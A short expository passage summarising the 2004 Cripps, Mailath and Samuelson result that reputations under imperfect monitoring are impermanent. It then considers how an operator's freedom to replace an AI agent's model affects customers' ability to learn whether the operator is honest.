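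An operator may eventually lose a good reputation even if it keeps its name. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) studies a long-lived seller whose customers see only noisy evidence of its effort. Some customers believe the seller might be a type that always works hard. An ordinary seller can profit from that belief by cutting quality now and then, since a bad result might be bad luck. But each lapse makes bad results a little more common, and over a long enough record customers learn the seller's type. The theorem shows that a seller can't permanently sustain a reputation for behaviour that it would have no reason to keep up if customers knew its type.

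The proof assumes that the seller's type never changes. An AI agent's operator can replace the model at any time, which gives customers a new reason to be uncertain and makes their old evidence less useful. This gives an honest operator a continuing reason to prove itself, but it also means that customers may never have enough relevant evidence to identify a dishonest one.
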